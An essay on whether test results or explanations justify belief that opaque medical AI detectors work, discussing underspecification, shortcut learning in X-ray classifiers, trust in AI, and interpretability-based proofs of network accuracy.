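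Those networks are old now, and later results are more mixed. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models on familiar data and on several kinds of unfamiliar data. In most cases, the models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the unfamiliar data, and the correlation was very strong. This helps people choose between models, but it doesn't mean that a model keeps its accuracy when the data change. Even the best model may do much worse than it did before. The correlation was also weaker for some datasets, including one for detecting tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, so these results should reassure the oncologist less than most other users.

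Underspecification is a strong objection to inferring that a system will work in one place because it worked in another, but a much weaker objection to testing itself. If the clinic runs the detector on 200 of its own scans with known diagnoses, it will almost certainly find out whether it has network A or network B. Duede holds that the networks' opacity makes it hard to discard the bad ones. That is true if all the test data come from the training hospital, but the clinic can use its own scans to discard network B without knowing anything about texture.

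A trial therefore justifies beliefs only about the version of the detector that was in the trial. If the engineer retrains the detector, he may have replaced network A with network B, even if the new version gets the same score on the same held-back scans. He should not describe the new version as clinically tested.

### Rare cases

Duede's other objection to relying on test scores is that real data often have "fat tails", meaning that extreme or peculiar cases are much more common than in data that follow a bell curve. A test set may include many such cases and still miss many others, so scientists may underestimate how badly a model will do.

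This objection needs some qualification. If every output simply counts as right or wrong, fat tails in the scans do not spoil an estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose the hospital tests the detector on n scans chosen at random from those it will meet in use. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that with at least 95% probability the measured error rate is within

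√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true one. For 1,000 scans this is about 4.3 percentage points, however strange the scans may be. Peculiar cases that are missing from the test set are no threat to the average, because the test set contains other peculiar cases in about the right proportion.

The objection is much stronger if some errors do far more harm than others. If one scan in 10,000 causes the detector to make a mistake worse than all its other mistakes put together, a test on 1,000 scans has about a 90% chance of containing no such scan. The measured error rate would then be accurate but would not reflect the most harmful mistake. The harm from errors probably doesn't vary this much for a cancer detector used by a doctor who can overrule it, but it could for a system that sets radiation doses automatically, as Therac-25 showed.

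It would be unreasonable to reject test results merely because they leave some uncertainty. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) makes this point about science that uses opaque AI. Some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by humans, because any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones may be wrong. Rejecting test results for that reason would mean rejecting the results of drug trials too.

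### Instruments and experts

People rely on thermometers and mathematicians without checking every reading or proof, and their reasons go beyond a record of past success. Duede argues that neither the reasons for relying on thermometers nor those for relying on mathematicians carry over to deep learning.

He divides instruments according to what produces their results. A Geiger counter depends on a physical process. Radiation entering its tube frees an electron from the gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, once they have found the conditions under which the instrument works. Astronomers in the seventeenth century did not know how telescope lenses magnified, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes. A computer simulation, by contrast, depends on a procedure that people designed from principles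 they understand, such as the mathematics of approximating solutions to equations. They may be unable to follow every step of the calculation, but they can examine the principles.

Duede argues that a deep-learning model has neither advantage. It is a mathematical function, so no physical law connects it to the world and guarantees its outputs. People didn't design the rules it learned and can't examine them as they could the principles of a simulation.

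If this is correct, it at least partly undermines Durán's comparison with the microscope. But Duede's explanation of the difference isn't fully convincing. A network whose internal values are fixed usually gives the same output for the same input, so it is at least as constant as mercury. The more important difference is that a few tests of a thermometer support conclusions about many other temperatures. If it is right at 0, 50 and 100 degrees, it is very probably about right at 75, because mercury expands smoothly. A scan consists of perhaps a million pixels, and a new scan doesn't lie between two that the detector got right in the way that 75 degrees lies between 50 and 100. Testing a network therefore takes many more cases than testing a thermometer, and those cases have to resemble the ones in which people will use it.

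As for experts, Duede thinks their reliability depends on having good reasons for what they claim. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still be justified in believing a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. But this is acceptable only because somebody has assessed the proof itself. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, which Duede is willing to suppose for the sake of argument, nobody can assess them. (He sets aside whether people can trust a machine as they trust a colleague, a difficulty that Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises about scientists' dependence on one another.)

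Not all experts are like mathematicians, however. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both see a bird in the woods and believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. They are right, but only the expert is justified, because the novice is guessing. Yet the expert cannot say precisely how she recognised it, and might say only that she knows her birds. Radiologists seem to fall between the mathematicians and the birdwatcher. They can point to an irregular margin, but probably cannot explain everything that makes a shadow look wrong to them. If a hospital can establish that a radiologist is good by comparing her reports with biopsies, the same comparison should presumably count as evidence when a network wrote the reports.

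Duede's own confidence in deep learning similarly seems to depend on its past success. He rejects the conclusion that belief in its reliability is never justified, because this would ignore the "astonishing scientific capabilities and breakthroughs" it has made possible. He hopes methods for studying how networks behave will provide a new kind of justification, but he describes these methods as promising and not yet robust. Until they improve, people who rely on these models have to get much of their justification from track records, which he considers insufficient by themselves.

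### Which cases the figure describes

Even an accurate figure from a well-run trial is an average over some class of cases, and any particular patient belongs to many classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. Suppose the oncologist's next patient is 36 and had her scan on the clinic's newest machine. The trial report might contain these results:

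| Patients with cancer | Number in trial | Cancers found | Share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Under 40 | 40 | 34 | 85% | 70% to 94% |
| Under 40, newest scanner | 3 | 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |

All three rows describe patients like her, but their results differ. The broadest class has the most data, although it leaves out facts about her that may matter. The narrowest class fits her best, but three cancers are too few to support a useful conclusion. No formula determines which row to use. A sensible choice is the narrowest class that still has a reasonable number of cases, which here is the patients under 40. If the detector really found 95% of cancers in that group, six or more misses in 40 cancers would happen only about once or twice in a hundred trials. But anyone who examines enough subgroups will find some that look bad by luck,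 so the oncologist should ask whether the hospital planned to examine this one before seeing the results and whether other data show the same thing.

Smart and colleagues conclude that, because machine-learning models are brittle, people have to restrict the domains in which they count the models as reliable. They illustrate what happens outside a domain with dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of it and get stuck. The method works well where the shiny surfaces are ponds, and a biologist who tested it only there would report excellent results.

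Durán suggests that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was reliable only locally. He describes it as a success in the US, but adds that reports have found many claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. This is weaker evidence of failure than it may look, because a recommendation can differ from the local doctors' judgement and still be right. Still, a hospital in Copenhagen would have been unwise to rely on figures from New York.

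The class of cases should also take account of who is using the system. If the trial tested the detector alone, it measured something different from how well the oncologist will do with its help. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply computational reliabilism to the human and the AI system together. A pair achieves complementarity if it makes fewer errors than either would alone:

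error of the pair < min(error of the human, error of the AI system).

Suppose the oncologist alone misses 12% of cancers and the detector alone misses 5%. If she sometimes overrules it when it is right, the two together might miss 8%. This is better than she does alone, but it isn't complementarity, because the detector does better by itself. Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as one more reliability indicator, but they don't think it is enough, because it is a relative measure. If the human missed 45% of cancers and the AI system missed 40%, a pair that missed 38% would show complementarity but still miss far too many. Complementarity is also an average over a dataset, so the pair may still do worse for some group of patients.

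### When a reliable system may still be unacceptable

Smart and colleagues think that the way people have adopted machine learning reflects an implicit reliabilism, in which people accept a system's outputs because it generally gets things right, although nobody can say how. They think this may be good enough for knowledge, and that many demands for explanations are misplaced. But they argue that in high-stakes settings a system also needs moral justification, which reliability does not provide.

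In the trial, the detector found 95% of cancers overall but 85% of those in patients under 40. Whether a hospital may use the detector on younger patients depends on what else the hospital could offer them, whether it warns them, and how it balances their interests against everyone else's. More precise error rates would help with this decision but would not be enough to settle it. A system has to be fair and safe to work properly, so good test results may justify believing that the detector is accurate without justifying the belief that it works properly.

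An explanation would not necessarily fill the gap. Knowing why the detector misses tumours in younger patients might help the engineer fix it, but would not settle whether the hospital should use it in the meantime. Smart and colleagues propose a robust set of human processes around the system's outputs, which they call a moral "wrapper". They also recommend continually checking that a model still fits the population it serves.

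### Trust without explanation

Philosophers have recently debated whether it can be appropriate to trust an AI system that nobody can explain. In this debate, trusting a system usually means more than believing it is reliable. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill. A patient may rightly feel betrayed if her doctor lies to her, whereas a driver whose car won't start has reason to feel disappointed at most. Other accounts leave out goodwill. For example, Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, connect trust with relying on a system while monitoring it less.

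In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but he argues that these are the wrong kinds to have towards AI and that the appropriate kinds don't require it. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, he gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to look after their cat. They may expect the friend to feel a moral obligation to do it. It isn't clear that an AI system can feel this, so it would be a mistake to trust one in that way. A more suitable model is handing over the authority to make certain decisions, as people do when they give someone power of attorney. The user then expects the system to perform as its makers said it would, and can blame the makers if it doesn't.

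Baron thinks that a record of accuracy is enough to justify merely relying on a system. People can measure whether its diagnoses are correct, and whether they remain correct for patients in America, Australia and Europe, without examining its inner workings. He also denies that anyone needs to be able to explain the system, even in principle. If you found an alien device in a field that suggested recipes you turned out to like, and it kept doing this for long enough, it would seem perfectly reasonable to rely on it, although no human could ever say how it works. He thinks an explanation would make relying on it easier but isn't strictly required.

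Fan replies in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that people cannot appropriately trust these systems because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) and considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson describes it, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis" for doing so.

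That condition is important, and the alien device meets it unusually easily. You find out whether you like each recipe as soon as you eat it, and a bad dinner does little harm. The detector's users learn much less from experience. When it flags a scan, a biopsy usually follows and shows whether it was right, but after an all-clear there may be no biopsy, so a missed tumour can go unnoticed for months or years. An oncologist could therefore use a poor detector for a long time and remember mostly its successes. In general, long use is weak evidence that something works if nobody checks the results. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications before a court found her guilty of fraud.

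This is a reason to run a proper trial that follows up the patients who got the all-clear, but not to think that an explanation is necessary, so Baron seems to be right on this point. Fan could also be right that people shouldn't trust an opaque system in some richer sense of the word, but the trial would still justify the oncologist's belief about how many cancers the detector finds.

### When test results are enough

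Internalists as well as reliabilists can accept test results as justification, because someone who defends a model by citing its results is giving a reason, which is what internalists ask for. Smart and colleagues write as if only reliabilists could accept them, and suggest that reliabilism may be the only available way to justify believing what these models produce.

Durán calls his theory externalist because the evidence comes from outside the algorithm. In epistemology, the term usually refers to the view that justification can depend on things outside the believer's own perspective. A trial report is outside the algorithm, but once the oncologist has read and remembered it, she can bring it to mind as a reason for her belief. Durán describes his indicators as "accessible" practices and methods, although he concedes that human limitations make some of them inaccessible. Kästner and colleagues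 can therefore treat test results as one way for a system to meet their second condition for trustworthiness, that the stakeholder would be justified in believing that it works properly.

Whether the results are enough depends on what she wants to believe. The trial doesn't justify believing that the detector misses at most 5% of cancers at her clinic and at most 10% in any age group. The detector missed 5% of cancers in the trial, but the true rate could easily be 6%, and it missed 15% of those in patients under 40. Even without an explanation, the trial would justify the more modest belief that the detector misses at most 7% overall, as long as the trial's patients and scanners were like those at her clinic and the engineer hasn't changed the detector since.

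If the results are not enough, another test is often the best remedy. A clinic with a new scanner can try the detector on scans from that machine, and a hospital that receives a new version of the detector can run it on scans with known diagnoses. An explanation becomes more attractive where further testing is slow, very expensive or impossible. To be 95% confident that the detector misses at most 5% of tumours of some rare type, the oncologist would need to see it find 59 of them without a miss. If one patient in 2,000 has such a tumour, finding 59 would take about 118,000 patients, and the engineer will probably have replaced the detector before the hospital has scanned that many.

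## What an explanation adds to test results

Test results may not show which of several mechanisms a system uses. If those mechanisms would perform differently on the oncologist's patients, evidence about which one the system uses is also evidence about how well it will work for her. An explanation can provide that evidence even if nobody has tested the system at her hospital.

### A calculation with two hospitals

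The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A cancer classifier is right about 95% of scans at hospital A, where the engineer trained and tested it, and the oncologist works at hospital B. There is a 0.7 probability that the classifier uses features of the tissue, in which case it will also be right 95% of the time at B. There is a 0.3 probability that it uses marks left by A's scanner, in which case it will be right only 60% of the time at B. Its expected accuracy at B is therefore

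0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845,

or 84.5%. More tests at A won't improve this estimate, because both mechanisms would score 95% there (a simple case of underspecification).

The engineer then applies an explanation method that outputs either "tissue" or "scanner marks". If the classifier uses tissue, the method outputs "tissue" with probability 0.9. If the classifier uses scanner marks, the method still outputs "tissue" with probability 0.2. Suppose the output is "tissue". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the classifier really uses tissue is now

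0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

| What the engineer knows | Probability that the classifier uses tissue | Expected accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from A only | 0.70 | 84.5% |
| Test results, and the method outputs "tissue" | 0.91 | 92% |
| Test results, and the method outputs "scanner marks" | 0.23 | 68% |

The bad result changes the estimate more than the good one does, but the good one is more likely (69% against 31%), and the average of the two new estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is the original 84.5%. So the engineer can't expect an explanation to raise his estimate on average, because if he could, he should have raised it already.

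Now suppose that the method outputs "tissue" 90% of the time whichever mechanism the classifier uses. The probability that the classifier uses tissue is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7, the same as before. The method is right about 90% of good classifiers, but its output is worthless as evidence because it gives the same answer just as often for bad ones.

The 92% is a weighted average over the two hypotheses. The classifier will be right either 95% or 60% of the time at B, and even with an informative method, there is still about a one in eleven chance that its accuracy is 60%. The oncologist might reasonably want better odds before believing that it works properly for her patients.

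### A hundred scans from hospital B

She could get much better odds by testing the classifier on 100 scans from her own hospital with known diagnoses. It would get about 95 right if it used tissue and about 60 if it used scanner marks. If she set the cutoff at 80, her chance of drawing the wrong conclusion would be less than one in 10,000 in either case. She also wouldn't have to assume that these are the only two possibilities. A score of 75 would be a sign that something else was going on, whereas the explanation method can only output "tissue" or "scanner marks".

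She would need far fewer than 100 scans to match the explanation. The classifier is 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6 times as likely to get a scan from B right if it uses tissue as it is if it uses scanner marks, so four correct answers in a row are about 6.3 times as likely. The output "tissue" is only 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely, so four correct answers are better evidence than the favourable explanation. One wrong answer and the output "scanner marks" are equally strong evidence that the classifier uses scanner marks, since each is eight times as likely if it does.

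Medical researchers also give tests priority. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer imaging, treats independent testing at several centres as the minimum standard for a model. Tests can also expose shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but are not what the engineer wanted the system to detect. *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, from Technology Networks, describes a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four cancer types. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur with another tumour feature, microsatellite instability, so a model can predict the mutation by detecting the instability. When the researchers tested models within groups of patients who were alike in the confounding feature, accuracy fell substantially, which revealed such shortcuts.

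This objection seems right whenever the oncologist can get labelled scans that resemble those of her future patients. She would then hardly need an explanation to decide whether to believe the classifier works, though one might still help the engineer repair a classifier that failed her test.

### When more testing is not enough

She may not be able to get such scans, for example if the tumours are very rare. If an explanation shows that the detector responds to irregular margins, and she knows that the rare tumours have irregular margins, she has some reason to expect the detector to find them. The reason isn't very strong, because the rare tumours may differ in other ways that affect the detector's output.

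A hospital also can't test a model on scans from a machine it hasn't bought yet. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from factory inspection. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.) The researchers examined a simple model that detects defective products by comparing photos of them with photos of sound ones. Explanations showed that the model relied partly on very fine detail in the image, including irrelevant background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smooths out such detail, the model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Ordinary tests on the original photos had not revealed this weakness.

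But the researchers confirmed the problem with a test, using altered versions of photos they already had. The explanation was useful because it suggested which of many possible changes to try. An engineer who learns that his detector may depend on a stamp can test this by pasting the stamp onto scans from hospital A, without waiting for patients at B.

Testing is also less informative if a system behaves differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during those tests. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, but anyone who understood the software could have discovered it. Researchers noticed the discrepancy without understanding the software, by measuring exhaust on the road. A tumour detector probably can't distinguish a test scan from any other scan. If it could,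 the oncologist would need either a disguised test or an explanation of how the detector works.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Sometimes it would be wrong to create the missing cases. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. But a third system, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

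The rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that sent asthma patients home because of this pattern would put them in great danger.

Nobody had looked inside the neural network, but the researchers inferred that it had learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same data. They could have corrected that fault, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment. So they chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight they could see and change.

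In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They trained a model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its risk score is a sum of separate parts:

score = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The model has one part for each feature and one for each of ten pairs of features. A doctor can look at a graph of each part and delete or redraw it, so the model is its own explanation. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives the researchers tried, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause.

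Testing the model on a hundred labelled patients from another hospital would not have settled this matter. If doctors there also rushed patients with asthma to intensive care, the model would have passed. Researchers needed to know what would happen to these patients without that care, but they could not ethically withhold it to find out. Caruana and colleagues point out that this is why researchers usually have to learn from the data available.

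The explanation was not enough by itself either, since the doctors had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Whether the model works properly also depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for a health insurer, who needs to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

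Testing and explanation pointed to the same fault in the COVID-19 detectors of 2020. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), a preprint later published in a journal, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks using the same method as several recent publications. They combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which came from scientific publications and websites. Any difference between the sources could therefore help a network get the right answer, as in Wu and Zhang's collection of faces. They also built a second dataset from hospitals in and around Valencia, hoping it would contain fewer such shortcuts.

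DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on X-rays held back from the dataset they had trained on. On X-rays from the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset a network had trained on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the image or the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. In the pair they show, the network's estimate that the patient without COVID-19 had the disease rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Hardly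 any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The maps suggested that the markers mattered, and the swap confirmed it, at least for those images.

Here the test at other hospitals would have been enough to reject the networks. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. For example, patient positioning differed between COVID-19 and other X-rays in a similar way in both datasets, so shortcuts may have raised even the AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. If a shortcut works at hospital B, an oncologist there could be justified in believing that the detector is accurate at B, but she would still have reason to doubt that it will stay accurate if the radiographers change how they position patients.

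An explanation can also reveal a fault to someone who doesn't know how to divide up the test results. Kauffmann and colleagues ran their own experiment with X-rays from the same two sources as the first dataset. Their classifier had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the patients with and without COVID-19. It classified every X-ray from the American hospital correctly, but on X-rays from the other source it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who didn't have COVID-19. Discovering this by testing required knowing which source each X-ray came from. The explanations revealed the likely reason without that information, by showing that the underlying model treated X-rays as similar because they had text on them.

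### X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by hiding parts of the image. They used 80% of a collection of 93,203 chest X-rays to train networks to recognise five conditions. They then tested the networks on the remaining X-rays with either the lungs or everything else hidden. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible.

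For other networks, the researchers blacked out a rectangle over the lungs in every image. These networks still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, whereas a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray had 0.60. This doesn't prove that every network relied on something irrelevant. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs may be visible beyond the edge of the rectangle. The pneumonia result is harder to explain this way, because pneumonia is an infection of the lungs themselves.

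Masking is halfway between an explanation and a test. It helps the engineer learn how the network produces its outputs without inspecting its internals, and it requires only altered copies of images the engineer already has.

### What finding no fault is worth

In all of these cases, the explanations mainly justified disbelief. This may be partly because of what researchers choose to publish. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits using explanations have repeatedly found hidden faults in accurate models, but an audit that finds nothing makes a less interesting paper. Another reason is that, as with single scans, unfavourable evidence counts for more than favourable evidence.

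Some results are favourable. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) separated the internal activity of a model trained on mammograms into many simpler features. The features most active for a given finding, such as a mass, often matched its actual location. But Nakka also found confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions.

The more likely an explanation was to reveal a fault in the system if there was one, the more it should reassure the oncologist when it reveals none. For example, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about Caruana's work, the pneumonia rules of the 1990s didn't mention chest pain or heart disease, so nobody suspected a problem there. The later model revealed that both appeared to lower risk, and the researchers now believe that the old neural network had learned this too. Anyone who had checked the rules,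 fixed the asthma problem and then trusted the network would have been wrong.

Sourget and colleagues found a similar problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Their networks did little better than guessing when the disc was missing (an AUC of 0.58 or less) and much better when only the disc was visible (0.78), as one would hope. But a further experiment showed that, although the networks were using the right part of the image, their outputs were affected by the size of the visible disc, which alone doesn't indicate glaucoma.

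A heat map, which shows only where a network responds, would be a poor way to detect this kind of fault. Suppose that half of the 0.3 probability of scanner marks in the two-hospital example is for a stamp in the corner of the scan, and half is for grain that the scanner adds to the tumour itself. The method outputs "tissue" with probability 0.2 if the classifier uses the stamp, but 0.9 if it uses the grain, because the grain is on the tumour. After the output "tissue", the probability of the good mechanism is

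0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.79,

and expected accuracy at B is about 88% instead of 92%. Looking at more heat maps wouldn't help much, since a method that can't distinguish grain from tissue on one scan will probably fail on the next 300 too. People may also be unable to see the feature at all. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks could tell patients' race from medical images that gave human experts no visible clue.

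The choice of scans also matters. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news article, reports on an audit of four models' heat maps for chest X-rays. On typical cases, the maps were no better at locating disease than a template based on average anatomy. Two of the models clearly responded to the individual image, but only on unusual cases. An oncologist would learn little from a map that highlights the place where tumours usually are. She should ask for many maps of tumours in unusual places. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

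The engineer can plant faults in models to estimate how often a method misses them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes ten models trained to classify skin lesions, with a microscope artefact added to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. The importance that the ICON method assigned to the artefact rose from about 0% to 43% as the artefact became more common. Two older scores stayed high however common it was, so a high score from either would have been little evidence of a fault. If a method reliably detects reliance on planted stamps and finds no such reliance in the oncologist's detector, she has good reason to believe that it doesn't rely on stamps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) took a similar approach to collections of COVID-19 X-rays, using shortcut detectors that the researchers had first checked. The researchers found shortcuts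 based on sharpness and contrast in one collection but not in three others. These results don't establish whether the networks could still use the markers.

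## Turning an explanation into a proof of performance

In the examples so far, an explanation could only raise or lower the probability that a system works. For some very small networks, researchers have used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network's algorithm makes such a proof shorter. Their networks do something far simpler than detecting cancer, so it is easier to see how understanding the algorithm helps.

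### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 networks, each with a different random seed, on fewer than 2.5% of these inputs. The networks are transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, but with only one layer and about 8,300 adjustable values. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

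A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention, and combines information from the items in proportion to their weights. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For example, if the input is 10, 50, 47, 3, then 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47, and nearly 98% of the total. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

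According to this explanation, the order of the numbers should hardly matter. When the researchers switched off the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Assuming the worst

Every theorem in the study has the same form:

share of possible inputs that the network gets right ≥ b.

The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a calculation, applied to the internal values of any network of this design, never gives a result higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. If the result is 0.95, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

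The simplest calculation is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, and the explanation suggests how. But the explanation is never complete, so whoever writes the proof has to assume that the parts of the network it leaves out reduce performance as much as they could. This is stricter than a common test in interpretability research, in which researchers switch off those parts, or set them to their average values, and check that the network still works.

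The study's "cubic" proof uses only some of the explanation. Suppose the input is 12, 30, 50, 7. Attention produces a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than the worst value in it. So, roughly, if the network is right when the first two numbers are both 12, and also when they are both 30, it is right when one is 12 and the other is 30. The proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It treats the last number separately because the network produces its answer at that position. The order of the numbers has a small effect that the explanation leaves out, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

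The shorter proofs simplify more of the network. Some of them replace its full table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, and treat the difference between the table and the pattern as an error of unknown direction. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
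| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Basic shorter proof | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| The same without one algebraic step | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention, cheaper error estimate | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct path, crude error estimate | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | 2¹³ |

The last column shows roughly how many separate values the calculation still has to supply because the explanation doesn't. The direct path is a minor route through the network that bypasses attention. The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the work of checking every input, and its guarantee is only 4.6 percentage points lower. The proof in the last row is worthless because it guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16,777,216 inputs.

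Worst-case assumptions easily become unrealistic. Suppose one part of a network adds a quantity y to a score and another part subtracts it, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But if we work out the worst case for each part separately, the first may add as little as 0 and the second may subtract as much as 10, so we can only conclude that the total is at least −10. That worst case is impossible because y would have to be 0 and 10 at once. The algebraic step that doubled one of the bounds avoids much of this problem by keeping the main part of such a quantity together, so that it cancels. The step works well because some parts of the actual network barely vary, which the researchers knew from studying its algorithm.

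### Better explanations and tighter bounds

The single pattern of attention describes some of the 151 networks more accurately than others. Gross and colleagues measured this accuracy by comparing the size of the pattern with that of the next most important one, which was about 620 times smaller on average. Among proofs of the same type, which are therefore about the same length, the bound was usually tighter for networks that the pattern described more accurately.

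The accuracy of the pattern is fairly loosely related to the bounds. In the type of proof where the relationship was clearest, accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. On the fitted line, a network whose main pattern was 750 times as large as the next would have a bound about five points higher than one where the ratio was 500. The trend also appeared in networks that found the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers, where it accounted for 22% to 42% of the variation. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

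Across proofs of all lengths, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the explanation have worse bounds. This happens because people use more of an explanation to shorten a proof, and shortening a proof nearly always weakens its bound. The bounds therefore reflect the quality of an explanation only when the proofs are about equally long.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these proofs mainly as a way to assess explanations, whatever method produced them. A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation behind it captures something real. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be inaccurate or nobody may have found a good way to turn it into a proof. For example, leaving out one algebraic step halved the bound, even though the network and its algorithm were the same.

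### Whether the understanding does the justifying

The tightest bound in these proofs came from checking every input, which is like running a trial on every possible patient and requires no understanding of the system. This weakens the proofs as support for the argument that understanding can justify a belief about how well a system works, even though they look like the best possible case for it.

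People can also check the shorter proofs without understanding the network. A mathematician can check the general argument, and a computer can repeat the arithmetic. Neither check requires knowing that the network attends to larger numbers, because the general argument holds for every network of this design, even an untrained one. If the researchers had been wrong about the algorithm, their calculation would have produced a weak but valid bound.

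When the oncologist reasoned about irregular margins, she used the engineer's explanation as a premise. If it was wrong, she could reason faultlessly and still believe that a bad detector works. In a proof of accuracy, by contrast, the explanation is not a premise and only helps someone decide which calculation to try.

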